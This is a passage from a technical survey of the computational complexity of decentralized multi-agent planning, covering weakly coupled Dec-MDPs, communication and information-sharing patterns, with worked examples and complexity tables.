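The complexity drops to NP only if agents cannot affect each other's states or observations at all. If one rover clears rubble from a site where another will drill, the second rover's chance of success depends on the first rover's work, and the theorem no longer applies. In 2009, Allen and Zilberstein studied three models with weak interactions of this kind, all of which are NEXP-complete, like the general problem.

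Each model is a special case of the Dec-MDP, so each is in NEXP. For the lower bounds, Allen and Zilberstein adapted the two-agent tiling quiz, in which the agents choose tiles for two random squares and then repeat the squares' addresses bit by bit. Each model rules out something the original quiz relies on, so in each proof they had to find another way to get the same information where it was needed. Allen's thesis contains the full constructions.

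### Separate rewards and shared dynamics

Suppose two delivery robots earn points for their own parcels but can block each other in a narrow corridor. The team's reward is a sum of local rewards, but the transitions are coupled. In the meeting problem, the transitions are independent and the reward is coupled.

The original quiz does not fit this model, because its last penalty depends on both agents' tiles. Allen moves agent 2's tile into agent 1's part of the state, so that agent 1's local reward can cover the whole tile test. Each agent's local reward also covers the check on its own echoed bits. The agents' observations are unchanged, so the same joint policies have value 0 as in the original quiz.

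A similar step works for every Dec-MDP, so requiring additive rewards does not by itself exclude any of them. Agent 1's part of the state can hold the whole original state and a record of the latest joint action, and each agent can observe its own latest action. Agent 1's local reward can then equal the team's reward, and agent 2's can always be zero.

This works only because the model doesn't require an agent to observe its own part of the state. If it did, agent 1 would see everything, and the problem would change completely. The other two models require both local full observability and additive rewards, so their hardness is more surprising.

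### One agent's finished task helps another

Becker, Lesser and Zilberstein introduced Dec-MDPs with event-driven interactions in 2004. Two agents have separate local states, which they fully observe, and separate additive rewards. They interact only through a list of dependencies. Each dependency consists of

- a proper event E of one agent, such as "rover 1 finishes clearing the site", which can occur at most once per run, and
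- a set D of state-action pairs of the other agent, such as "rover 2 drills at the site", at any time.

When agent i takes an action that belongs to some dependency, its transition probabilities Pᵢ(ŝᵢ′ | ŝᵢ, aᵢ, b) depend on a bit b, which is 1 if the partner's event has already occurred and 0 otherwise. For example, rover 2's drill might succeed with probability 0.9 at a cleared site and 0.2 at an uncleared one. After the attempt, rover 2 learns b. Such dependencies can express how one task enables another or improves its outcome in TAEMS, a task-modelling language used in practical systems.

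The tiling quiz violates the model's conditions in two places. When agent 1 repeats its address, the process compares one of its bits with a stored value that only agent 2 observes, so neither agent's local state contains both. The tile test has the same problem. Allen solves it by using dependencies to copy information from one local state to the other. Each step of the echo phase becomes four:

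| Sub-step | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | Agent 2 repeats its address bit. Saying "1" is an event. |
| B | Agent 1 repeats its own bit. A dependency writes agent 2's bit into agent 1's local state. |
| C | A dependency writes agent 1's bit into agent 2's local state. Agent 1 loses a point if agent 2's bit contradicts the stored value. |
| D | Agent 2 loses a point if agent 1's bit contradicts the stored value. An automaton in agent 1's local state reads both bits. |

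When an agent lies, the penalty reduces its partner's local reward. This deters lying just as well, because the team maximises the sum of the local rewards. In the test phase, agent 2 has to repeat its tile, another set of dependencies copies the tile to agent 1, and agent 1's local reward applies the tiling rules. The horizon grows from 4 log n + 4 to 10 log n + 6, so a board of side 2²⁰ takes 206 steps instead of 84.

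The thesis's construction has a gap in the phase that generates the addresses. Allen states that the transitions in this phase split trivially into one local function for each agent, but they do not, because agent 1's address has to contain the stored bit, which is in agent 2's local state. A dependency that passed the bit to agent 1 would reveal which bit the process is going to check.

The proof works if the bit is copied in the other direction. The process draws agent 1's address freely, and agent 2's local state contains a random position. When agent 1 receives the bit in that position, a dependency copies it to agent 2. The addresses and stored bits then have the same joint distribution as before, and agent 1 still doesn't know which bit agent 2 has.

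### How many dependencies are too many?

The number of dependencies in this proof grows with the length of the addresses. Allen and Zilberstein also state that the problem's complexity drops to NP if the number of dependencies is at most proportional to log |S|. Whether this is true depends on how much an agent has to remember.

Fix both agents' policies, and let h₁ and h₂ be their histories. If the agents share no random features, the probability of the pair is a product of factors of the form

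P₁(ŝ₁′ | ŝ₁, a₁, b₁) · P₂(ŝ₂′ | ŝ₂, a₂, b₂).

The bits b₁ depend on agent 2's history only through the times of its events, and the bits b₂ depend on agent 1's history in the same way. To predict agent 2, agent 1 therefore needs to know when its own events occurred and what it has learned about agent 2's events. Besides these, it needs to remember only the time and its current local state.

Suppose each event can occur at only one time. Agent 1 then remembers whether each of its own events occurred. For each of its partner's events, it remembers that the event occurred, that it didn't, or that it hasn't found out. With d dependencies, this gives at most 3ᵈ combinations. If d = log₂ |S|, this bound is about |S|^1.585, which is polynomial in |S|. For 1,024 states and ten dependencies, there are at most 59,049 combinations. A joint policy is then a pair of polynomial-size tables, which can serve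 as a short certificate, as finite-state controllers do, so the problem is in NP.

Allen's proof reaches this conclusion without restricting when events can occur. It adds one bit to an agent's local state for each dependency that affects the agent, and assumes these bits contain everything the agent needs. But the bits don't record when an event occurred, which can matter a great deal.

For example, suppose agent 2 draws a number k from 1 to 100, and its event occurs at step k. Agent 1's local state contains only a clock, but it can watch for the event. Agent 2 earns a reward of 1 if agent 1 presses a button at step 100 + k. Agent 1 always succeeds if it remembers k. If it remembers only that the event has occurred, it must press at the same step every time, so it succeeds with probability 0.01.

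The theorem itself is false when events can occur at many different times. An event that can happen at any of m steps conveys log m bits through its timing, so log m such events convey (log m)² bits. This is enough for a tiling quiz on a board of side 2^((log m)²) = m^(log m). The agents repeat their addresses in blocks of log m bits, one event per block, and the same method copies a random block of each address to the partner. The process handles one block at a time, so the number of states it needs is only polynomial in m. With m = 1,024, an address on a board of side 2¹⁰⁰ has 200 bits, or twenty blocks.

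Boards of this size can encode nondeterministic machines that run for m^(log m) steps. By the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, some of the problems these machines solve are outside NP. The event-driven problem with logarithmically many dependencies is therefore outside NP. It is still much easier than the general problem, because an agent must remember at most (T + 1)² possibilities for each dependency. Under the short-horizon convention, a policy table then has |S|^(O(log |S|)) entries, more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

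In their proof sketch, Allen and Zilberstein make a stronger claim than their theorem. They say that the coverage set algorithm takes time exponential only in the number of dependencies, and conclude that a logarithmic number gives polynomial solution time. That would put the problem in P. But the same paper reports an upper bound for the class that is exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of interactions. The thesis drops the claim and argues only that the problem is in NP.

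A single dependency is enough to make the problem NP-hard. In the graph-colouring version of the one-decision team problem, each agent receives one of N vertices and chooses one of three colours. One dependency can encode this problem if, after both agents have chosen, agent 2's event occurs at one of 3N steps, determined by its vertex and colour. The dependency lets agent 1's local state record that step, so agent 1's local reward can penalise a bad pair of colours. Agent 2's vertex and colour could also be sent as separate bits at fixed times, which takes twelve dependencies for a graph with 1,000 vertices.

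For two agents with a short horizon and no shared random features, the complexity is as follows:

| Dependencies | Complexity |
|---|---|
| none | polynomial time, because the problem splits into two MDPs |
| a fixed number, at least one | NP-complete |
| proportional to log \|S\|, each event possible at only one time | NP-complete |
| proportional to log \|S\|, events possible at many times | outside NP, but solvable by a guessing machine in time \|S\|^(O(log \|S\|)) |
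| polynomially many | NEXP-complete |

### Two people and one rowboat

Guo and Lesser studied agents that interact even less directly. Each agent's transitions and rewards are independent of the other agent, and only its available actions depend on the global state. In Allen's example, two people act separately but share one rowboat for crossing a stream. Once one has rowed across, the other can no longer choose to row. An action can also create options. If only one of two people has the key to a shared workspace, unlocking the door lets both use it.

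Guo and Lesser proved that the problem is NP-hard, but nobody knew whether it was harder until Allen and Zilberstein proved that it is NEXP-complete.

The proof depends on agents seeing which actions are available to them. If one person finds the boat gone, they learn something about what the other has done. In the echo phase of the quiz, agent 1 normally chooses between saying 0 and 1. The new version has four actions, a₀₀, a₀₁, a₁₀ and a₁₁, where the first digit is agent 1's own bit and the second is the bit agent 2 has just given. If agent 2 said 0, only a₀₀ and a₁₀ are available. Agent 1 can still choose its own bit, but either action also records agent 2's bit in agent 1's local state.

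Agent 2 then has only one available action, which records agent 1's bit. In the test phase, agent 1's only available action is to name agent 2's tile. These forced actions replace the dependencies in the event-driven proof, and the rest of the proof is almost unchanged. The phase that generates the addresses also needs a forced action, which copies the stored bit.

NEXP-completeness also requires policies that depend on histories, as in the general definition of a Dec-POMDP. The agents in the tiling quiz have to remember whole addresses that no longer appear in their local states. Both the paper and the thesis, however, describe a local policy in this model as a mapping from local states to available actions. If agents could use only such mappings, the problem would be in NP, because a table with one action for each local state and set of available actions is a short certificate.

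These are worst-case results, and many rowboat problems are easy. Allen and Zilberstein note that Guo's planning algorithm, which prunes the sets of available actions, can solve potentially large instances. To predict which problems are easier in practice, Allen's thesis proposes an information-theoretic measure of how strongly the agents influence a problem. In experiments, the running time of exact dynamic programming correlates with this measure.

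### When a short record of the interaction is enough

The number of links between agents is a poor guide to complexity, because a single dependency can carry a lot of information if its timing varies, and an agent may have many dependencies without needing to remember anything about them. Shen, Becker and Lesser (2006), in *Agent interaction in distributed POMDPs and its implications on complexity*, focus instead on whether each agent can encode its history of interaction compactly.

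Such an encoding lowers the worst-case complexity to NP if it has only polynomially many possible values, the agent can update it from one step to the next, and it retains everything from the interaction that matters for acting optimally. If the agent also observes its local state, its policy is then a table over local states, times and encoded histories. The argument for events with fixed times is an example, with at most 3ᵈ encoded histories. In the independent class without shared random features, the interaction history is empty.

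In the tiling quiz, by contrast, an agent must be able to give a different answer for each of n² addresses, so no encoding with polynomially many values is enough. The condition helps explain why a class is easy, but researchers still have to find an encoding for each class and prove that it loses nothing.

### Sensors that work with their neighbours

In a networked distributed POMDP, each reward involves only a small group of neighbouring agents. The model allows hidden shared features, such as a moving target, which make planning NEXP-hard even with two sensors. The network structure therefore does not lower the worst-case complexity.

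Limited interaction does help when there are many agents. Ten sensors in a row, each with 128 possible policies, have 128¹⁰ joint policies, or about 10²¹. But if each part of the reward depends on only two neighbouring sensors, a planner can first compute the value of every pair of policies for each pair of neighbours, which takes 9 × 128² = 147,456 evaluations. It can then work along the row, keeping the best total for each policy of the latest sensor. The result is optimal, and the same method works for any network without loops.

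The saving applies to the number of agents, not the length of their histories, so at longer horizons even one pair of agents has too many combinations of policies to list.

### Planning with influences instead of policies

Agents can also affect each other directly in ways that are simple to summarise. *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010) defines transition-decoupled POMDPs, in which an agent's local state has three kinds of features: those the agent controls, those no agent controls (such as the time of day), and those other agents control that affect this agent's transitions. An agent can change the conditions for its partner's next action but cannot interfere with an action already under way.

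In one example, a satellite can plan a route for a rover. The rover's trip takes six hours without a plan. A plan cuts it to three hours with probability 0.9, for an average of 3.3 hours. To decide what to do, the rover needs to know how likely the plan is to be ready at each hour, but not what else the satellite does.

Witwicki and Durfee call this summary an influence, and their algorithm searches over influences instead of whole policies. Suppose one rover can prepare a site only between hours 3 and 4, and another rover wants to use the site later. Before preparing the site, the first rover can visit other places, each of which takes one, two or three hours with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If it makes two visits, it is ready by hour 3 with probability 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.33. With five places to choose from, there are 20 ordered pairs of visits. All of them have the same influence,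 so the planner can keep only the most valuable pair when it coordinates the two rovers.

If the first rover can prepare the site at any time, describing its influence on the second rover takes one probability for each time step. If the second rover can also observe things that help it predict when the site will be prepared, the probabilities must depend on those observations too. The description can then become as complicated as the policies it replaces.

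The restriction does not lower the worst-case complexity. Witwicki and Durfee point out that event-driven Dec-MDPs translate directly into their model, so their model is also NEXP-hard. Their algorithm can still find provably optimal plans, and it saves time when many policies have the same influence. *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2011) combines several aspects of weak coupling to derive new complexity bounds for optimal planning.

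### Deadlines, precedence and a polynomial algorithm

Beynier and Mouaddib (2005), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Decentralized Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Constraints*, claim polynomial time for a class of problems with weakly linked agents. Each mission is a fixed graph of tasks. Each task belongs to one agent and has an earliest start time, a deadline, and uncertain duration and resource use. Some tasks cannot start until other agents have finished theirs. In their example, three robots explore radioactive terrain, and two of them must photograph targets before the third takes measurements. The agents don't communicate, so each has to decide when to start its next task without knowing whether its partners are ready.

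The algorithm gives each agent its own MDP. A state records the last task, the interval in which the agent carried it out and the remaining resources. To make an agent consider its partners, the algorithm subtracts an opportunity cost from its reward. If an agent finishes late and thereby delays a partner's task by Δt, the cost is

OC(Δt) = V(0) − V(Δt),

where V(Δt) is the expected value of the partner's task and everything after it when the earliest possible start is Δt later. The algorithm works backwards through the mission and computes one value for each state, so its running time is proportional to the total number of states. It can handle missions with 200 tasks, for which three agents have about 250,000 states each.

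Beynier and Mouaddib state as a theorem that the decision process itself "is polynomial in the number of states". Their proof only bounds the running time of their algorithm, and they later write that the approach "is not optimal", mainly because it overestimates opportunity costs. The algorithm calculates the cost of each delay as if the agent's partner would otherwise have started on time, although the partner may also be waiting for another agent.

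For instance, suppose robot 1 can gain 3 by starting its task late, but this could delay robot 3, which would lose the team 5. Robot 3 also has to wait for robot 2, which is late half the time. Robot 1's late start therefore loses the team only 2.5 on average, so robot 1 should start late. The algorithm counts the full 5, so robot 1 starts early and the team gains 0.5 less on average than it could have.

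The algorithm also approximates some of its probabilities by assuming that agents start every task as soon as they can, even if their final policies tell them to wait. When it calculates opportunity costs, it assumes that the partner has as many resources left as possible. Temporal constraints therefore make fast approximate planning possible on large missions, but the theorem doesn't show that an optimal plan can be found in polynomial time.

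## Does sending messages make planning easier?

The robots exploring radioactive terrain delay one another partly because none can report that it is running late. If they could send messages, each would have more information to act on, but the planner would also have to decide when they should send them and what they should say. Pynadath and Tambe (2002, reposted 2011) analysed how communication affects complexity in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*. They extended the Dec-POMDP with a set of messages for each agent. In every step, the agents observe, send messages and then act. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, but sending them reduces the team's reward.

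Pynadath and Tambe classified problems by what the agents observe and what messages cost. For two or more agents and a short horizon, their grid is as follows:

| Messages | Full observability | Joint full observability | No restriction on observations | No observations at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
| at any cost | P-complete | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | NP-complete |
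| free | P-complete | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |

Messages make no difference in the outer columns, because agents that all see the state have nothing to tell each other, and neither do agents that see nothing. In the last column, a joint policy is a fixed list of joint actions, so it can serve as a short certificate. Removing the agents' sensors therefore lowers the complexity, but it also lowers the value. On the four-cell strip, robots that cannot even sense their own positions meet with probability at most 0.512, compared with 0.6144 for robots that can.

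Pynadath and Tambe also advise designers to make planning easier by adding sensors until the team's observations determine the state. According to their own grid, this works only if messages are free.

### Free messages

If sending messages does not reduce the reward and each message can hold an agent's whole observation, it is optimal for every agent to send its observation at every step. The agents can then work out which messages they would have sent under any other communication policy and act as they would have under that policy, so they cannot do worse.

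If the agents share all their observations at every step, a Dec-MDP becomes a multi-agent MDP, because every agent knows the state. A Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP with the whole team as its single agent. In the tiling quiz, the agents could tell each other their squares and pass every test, even on the board that cannot be tiled.

The bottom row of the grid applies only if messages are large enough for the agents to share everything they observe. If each observation has twenty bits and the free channel carries only one bit per step, the agents cannot do this.

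### Why a small price is enough to keep planning hard

In 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein studied a similar model, the Dec-POMDP with communication (Dec-POMDP-Com). It extends the Dec-POMDP with an alphabet Σ of messages and a cost C(σ) for each message σ. Staying silent is treated as sending a null message, which has zero cost. Each agent has one policy for actions and another for messages, and both can depend on all the observations and messages it has received.

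Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that costly messages leave the worst-case complexity of planning unchanged, because the cost may be too high for the agents to use them. The cost is certainly too high if it exceeds the largest possible difference in total reward between two runs. If the agents always acted as if no message had arrived, they would lose at most that difference, and only in runs where they would otherwise have incurred the larger cost of a message. The problem without messages is therefore a special case of the problem with costly ones.

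Exact planning remains NEXP-hard if sending a message carries any positive penalty. In the tiling quiz, a policy that ever sends a message falls short of the required value of 0, even if the penalty is only a millionth of a point. The agents must therefore pass the quiz without sending any messages.

Approximate planning for Dec-MDPs does become easy when sending messages reduces the reward only slightly. Suppose the agents can exchange their observations, and each exchange reduces the reward by c. A planner can solve the multi-agent MDP in polynomial time and have the agents exchange observations at every step. Over T steps, this reduces the total reward by at most cT. No joint policy can do better than the multi-agent MDP's optimal policy, so the plan is within cT of the optimum. Without messages, finding a plan within a fixed distance of the optimum is NEXP-hard.

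On the four-cell strip, exchanging positions after the first move gives a value of 0.7168 − c. The robots can do better if robot 2 sends a message only when its first move has failed and it is still in cell 4. Robot 1 goes to cell 2 as before, but if it receives the message, it then heads for cell 3 instead of waiting. Robot 2's first move fails with probability 0.2, so the value is 0.7168 − 0.2c, and communicating is worthwhile if c is below 0.512. If robot 2 sends no message, robot 1 knows that robot 2 has reached cell 3, and c is not deducted.

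Even deciding whether to send a single message can take a lot of computation. Pynadath and Tambe consider an agent that sees the team has reached its goal when its partners may not know. One earlier system always announced this, while another, STEAM, did so only if the probability of miscoordination times the resulting loss exceeded the penalty for sending the message. Pynadath and Tambe's exact test compares the team's expected reward with and without the message, with all other decisions fixed. It sums over every sequence of states and observations, so it takes time exponential in the horizon.

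### What the agents should send

*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein 2008, reposted 2011) assumes that whenever an agent sends its observation, it also receives its partner's, and the team incurs only one communication penalty. In a Dec-MDP, every exchange therefore reveals the full state to both agents.

If all messages except silence also cost the same, the agents never need to send anything but their latest observations. Together, these observations determine the state, and once both agents know the state, nothing in their earlier histories can improve their plans. Commitments, instructions and feedback cannot raise the best achievable value, though they might make it easier to find a good approximate plan.

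The result does not hold if some messages carry a larger penalty than others. A robot might then reduce its penalty by sending only one of its coordinates, or its distance from a known landmark. The result also requires both robots to send their observations. If only robot 1 sent its observation, robot 2 would know the state but not what robot 1 had seen earlier. Robot 1's next action could depend on those earlier observations, so robot 2 might benefit from receiving the whole history.

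Goldman and Zilberstein also show that observations can replace direct messages. They add one bit to the state, which determines whether the agents are acting or talking. In a talking step, each agent names its latest observation as its action, and its partner observes what it named. Their construction covers only steps in which both agents talk. To allow silence, the state can also store both agents' latest observations, with each agent observing its own again. The new problem is only polynomially larger and is still a Dec-MDP, so direct messages cannot make Dec-MDPs harder than NEXP.

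### Independent agents that can talk

A Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations remains NP-complete when the agents can exchange messages. Between exchanges, an agent learns nothing about its partner except that the partner has stayed silent. Each agent's decision to stay silent depends only on its own history since the last exchange, so the probability of a pair of histories is still the product of their separate probabilities. After an exchange, both agents start again from a known state.

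An agent therefore needs to know only its current local state, the time, the state revealed by the last exchange, and when that exchange took place. Goldman and Zilberstein leave out the time of the last exchange, but it is necessary because a robot that was in cell 4 one step ago is probably closer to cell 4 than one that was there ten steps ago. Even with this time included, the policies are polynomial-size tables, which can serve as certificates.

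These tables can be much larger than the ones for silent agents, even though messages leave the problem in the same complexity class. For two robots on a 10 × 10 grid with a horizon of 30, messages can increase each robot's action table from 3,000 entries to as many as 465 million.

The proof also depends on mutual exchange. With one-way messages, an agent could receive a long series of messages without sending any. Its behaviour might depend on the whole series, and then a short table would not be enough to describe it.

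NP-hardness follows from the one-decision team problem if the penalty for sending messages is too high for agents to use them. Goldman and Zilberstein state that the goal-oriented case is also NP-complete, but their argument shows only that it is in NP. Its NP-hardness follows from the problem of choosing among many meeting places, if the penalty for a message exceeds the reward for any meeting.

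Goldman and Zilberstein (2008) use message exchanges to break a problem into smaller ones. Each exchange reveals the state, which determines a separate policy for each agent to follow until the next exchange. If under every such policy the agent just heads for a local goal, a planner can find the best scheme of this kind in polynomial time. The result is an approximation, because an optimal joint policy may need more complicated behaviour between exchanges.

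### Links that work only some of the time

Agents cannot always choose when to talk, because jamming may cut them off or they may have to be close together. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models such cases. In its semi-decentralised POMDP, the state and the agents' actions influence how long each agent remains cut off. Connected agents pool their histories of actions and observations and choose their actions together, while the others rely on their own memories. An agent may therefore have a reason to go somewhere with a better connection.

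Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP, the Dec-POMDP-Com, a model in which information arrives after a fixed delay, and a centralised POMDP for several agents. One framework can therefore describe all these forms of communication, but the problems are not all equally hard unless PSPACE = NEXP. The translation into a centralised POMDP puts the agents' entire histories into the observations, so the new problem can be exponentially larger. It also lets the central planner choose policies that agents without a connection could not follow. The result does not show that a solver for centralised problems can handle all these problems efficiently.

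Al-Husseini and colleagues also conclude that their model is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP. This result requires a short finite horizon, since the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable. The lower bound follows directly because the model includes teams that never connect.

A link that nearly always works does not make planning easier in the worst case either. Suppose it fails with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of everything else. In the tiling quiz on a board of side 2²⁰, the link fails at all 84 steps with probability 10⁻¹⁶⁸. A joint policy with value 0 must avoid penalties even in those runs, so such a policy still exists only if there is a consistent tiling.

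Such tiny probabilities hardly matter in practice, where an occasional connection can be very useful. Al-Husseini and colleagues developed an exact search algorithm and tested it on small problems in which the agents connect only in certain situations:

| Problem and horizon | Never connected | Sometimes connected | Always connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger behind a door, 10 steps | 15.18 in 271 s | 34.72 in under 1 s | 60.51 in under 1 s |
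| fighting fires, 5 steps | −7.07 in 29 s | −7.07 in 49 s | −6.98 in 37 s |
| Mars rovers that connect near survey sites, 6 steps | 18.62 in 4 s | 18.62 in 143 s | 20.07 in 3 s |
| medical evacuation by sea and air, 7 steps | 3.27 in 2 s | 6.36 in 33 s | 6.62 in 1 s |

In the tiger problem, the agents connect with probability 0.75 whenever both listen at the doors. These connections more than double the value and make planning far faster, because the algorithm can plan from a shared belief after each exchange instead of from separate histories. In the other three problems, planning took longer with an occasional connection than with none, and in two of them the connection did not raise the value. The algorithm has to handle both shared and separate histories, and this is slow when it can merge few of them.

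### One agent observes and the other acts

In remote control, a sensor observes the whole state but cannot act, and a controller chooses the actions but sees only what the sensor sends. *Pragmatic Communication for Remote Control of Finite-State Markov Processes* (Talli, Santi and colleagues, 2024) compares systems in which the controller requests updates with systems in which the sensor decides when to send them. Each update contains the current state, carries a penalty of β, and arrives without delay or loss.

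Letting the sensor decide when to send a message is at least as good as having the controller request updates, because the controller can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step and then stays broken. If the controller has to know about the breakdown immediately, it must request an update at every step until the breakdown happens, whereas a sensor that decides for itself needs to send only one message, when the machine breaks.

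Remote control is much easier than the general Dec-MDP. Each update gives both agents the state, so the controller needs to remember only the last state it received and how long ago that was. The sensor also needs the current state. For a short horizon, policy tables indexed by this information and the time can serve as certificates, so both versions are in NP. They are also NP-hard, because they include the case where the controller gets no updates and must act without observing the state, as in the last column of Pynadath and Tambe's grid.

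Talli and colleagues nevertheless state that their algorithm finds an optimal policy in polynomial time when the controller requests updates. This cannot be true in general unless P = NP. Their proof treats the last received state and its age as the state of an ordinary MDP, but the controller's belief also depends on its actions since then, as they note elsewhere.

A two-step example shows how the algorithm can fail. Suppose the penalty for updates is too high to justify them, and the controller chooses action a or b at each step. Choosing a first earns a reward of 0.1. Choosing a twice earns another 1, choosing b twice earns 2, and mixing them earns nothing more. The algorithm's update rule assigns the same future value to both first actions, so it picks a for the extra 0.1. Ignoring discounting, its total reward is 1.1 instead of 2.

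When the sensor decides, Talli and colleagues can get as close to the optimum as they like by solving a single-agent POMDP. Each action in this POMDP combines a control action with a rule that specifies for every state whether to send it. With 30 states, there are 2³⁰ such rules, or about a billion. A faster method improves the two agents' policies in turn, but it can stop at a suboptimal pair. In their simulations, it did well on control tasks but less well when the controller only had to estimate the state.

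### When confirmations get lost

The short tables for remote control work only if the sensor knows what the controller has received. If the link loses messages, the controller can send acknowledgements, but the link may lose those too. A sensor that receives no acknowledgement cannot tell whether its message or the acknowledgement was lost. *On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes over Imperfect Links* (Planchon, Chiariotti and colleagues, 2026) describes such problems as still intractable. Optimal policies may depend on the agents' full histories, and it remains open whether policies based on the last received state and its age can always be optimal.

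Planchon and colleagues found a way round this for sensors that can see what the controller does. If the controller always acts differently depending on whether a message has arrived, its action doubles as an acknowledgement. They call such policies revealing, and a policy under which the sensor never sends anything also counts. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a discount factor γ and a probability ε of losing a message, they prove that optimal policies are revealing whenever

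β > γε(1 − ε)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the price has to exceed 1.71, which is more than the team can earn in a single step. At such prices, the best policy may be never to send a message. But in simulations, revealing policies were often optimal at much lower prices. Planchon and colleagues also tested a simple scheme without acknowledgements on 60 random control problems with six states, two actions and a price of 0.05. With up to 10% of messages lost, the scheme's value was always within 3% of the optimum with perfect acknowledgements, and it equalled that optimum in three quarters of the problems.

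## Which fixed patterns of information sharing make planning tractable?

Some teams exchange information on a schedule set in advance. Two radio stations might receive each other's traffic logs one step late, or a group of robots might synchronise their records once an hour. The exchange doesn't reduce the team's reward and the agents don't choose when it happens, so the planner only has to decide how they act on what they know. The timing of the exchange largely determines how hard planning is.

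### Everything, one step late

Under one-step delayed sharing, each agent knows its own latest observation and everything all the agents observed and did up to the previous step. *Decentralized control of finite state Markov processes* (Hsu and Marcus, 1982) showed that dynamic programming can find an optimal policy for finite-state systems with this pattern.

Suppose two stations share a channel. Their traffic comes in bursts: a station that had a packet in the last step has a new one with probability 0.8, and otherwise with probability 0.2. A station must send a packet immediately or lose it. The team earns 1 if exactly one station sends a packet and the other stays silent. Since each station knows the other's traffic from the last step, they can agree on a different plan for each case:

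| Packets in the last step | Both stations send whatever they have | Only one station may send |
|---|---|---|
| neither station | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| one station | 0.68 | 0.80, if it is the station that was busy |
| both stations | 0.32 | 0.80 |

Choosing the better plan in each case gives a long-run average of 0.68 per step. Without any exchange the best average is 0.5, and with immediate exchange it is 0.75. Old information is useful here because it helps predict what the partner has now.

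### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a general method for such problems. They divide what each agent knows into common information, which every agent has, and private information. They then imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. At each step:

1. The coordinator chooses a rule for each agent, called a prescription, which maps the agent's private information to an action.
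2. Each agent looks up its private information in its rule and takes the action it finds there.
3. The agents share whatever the schedule requires, and the coordinator receives this as its next observation.

The coordinator faces a single-agent POMDP. The hidden state consists of the system state and all the agents' private information, and each action is a list of rules. The coordinator can therefore act optimally based on its belief over the hidden state, and single-agent POMDP solvers apply.

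The agents can carry out the coordinator's plan without a real coordinator. Each has the common information, so it can work out which rules the coordinator would choose and follow its own rule. Conversely, a coordinator can reproduce any joint policy of the original team, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

The method requires the common information to accumulate without loss, because otherwise the coordinator could not update its belief. A fixed protocol that does not depend on the common information must also determine what each agent keeps privately.

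The proof has to simplify both agents' policies at the same time, which it does by using the coordinator. For independent agents, it was enough to fix one agent's policy and show that the other has a simple best response. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this argument fails here. If agent 2's policy uses every detail of the common history, agent 1 may need those details to predict agent 2.

### Counting the rules

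In the radio example, a rule specifies what a station does when it has a packet and what it does when it has none. Each case allows two actions, so each station has four possible rules, and the two stations together have 16 possible pairs of rules. The relevant common information is the last step's traffic, which has four possible values. The coordinator therefore compares 4 × 16 = 64 combinations per step.

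Searching over whole strategies takes far more work than the coordinator's approach. Suppose the stations plan for three steps from a known start. By the third step there are 16 possible shared histories, and each station's complete strategy has 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 entries. The search must therefore cover 2⁸⁴ pairs of strategies, while the coordinator needs 16 + 64 + 64 = 144 comparisons.

Sharing history makes planning easier, but private information can still make a single step computationally hard. If each station instead saw one of 30 possible queue lengths before deciding whether to send, it would have 2³⁰ possible rules, and the coordinator would have to choose from 2⁶⁰ pairs of rules in every situation. Choosing the best pair is the one-step team problem, which is NP-complete.

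Bernstein and colleagues describe Hsu and Marcus's algorithm as tractable. This is true of its dependence on the horizon, but one-step delayed sharing does not make exact planning polynomial in general. For a fixed number of agents and a short horizon, the complexity is:

| When the agents share everything | Joint observations determine the state | State partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| immediately | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
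| one step late | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| every K steps, for a constant K | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| never | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |

The results in the two middle rows follow from arguments like those for independent agents. If the joint observations determine the state, the common information reduces to the last shared state, the actions taken there and the time. The rules then fit into a polynomial-size table that can serve as a certificate. If the state is partly hidden, a nondeterministic machine can explore the tree of shared histories depth-first and guess the rules at each node. The lower bounds come from the one-step team problem, in which the partner's observation arrives too late to help, and from single-agent POMDPs.

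The coordinator method remains correct when the agents never share anything, but it no longer saves work, because the coordinator receives no observations and each of its rules has to cover every private history.

### Meeting every K steps

Sharing information at every step with a one-step delay takes a lot of communication. *A Separation Theorem for Periodic Sharing Information Patterns in Decentralized Control* (Ooi, Verbout and colleagues, 1997) studies teams that share everything once every K steps. It compares this to a group that makes decisions every hour but meets once a day, so K = 24.

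When agents share all their information every K steps, they can provably replace the whole shared history with a belief about the current state after each exchange, because no older private information still matters. The planner can therefore work backwards one exchange at a time, choosing a joint plan for the K steps that follow each. The intervals may also vary, provided everyone knows them in advance.

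If the joint observations determine the state, the agents need to share only their latest observations and actions, which reduces the amount of data by a factor of K. For finite systems of this kind, planning N blocks takes about N times as much computation as planning K steps without sharing. The difficulty is therefore confined to a single block, but it grows very quickly with the block's length. With two observations and two actions per agent, the numbers are:

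| K | Private histories per agent in one block | Pairs of plans for each shared situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 14 | about 268 million |
| 4 | 30 | about 10¹⁸ |

For the group that meets once a day, a plan for one member would need more than 33 million entries.

Nayyar and colleagues divide the blocks further, so that the coordinator chooses rules for one step at a time. It then has fewer options at each step, but its belief depends on the rules it has chosen since the last exchange, so it must plan for more beliefs. According to Bernstein and colleagues, a 1996 algorithm by Ooi and a co-author has the same problem, because its state space grows doubly exponentially with K.

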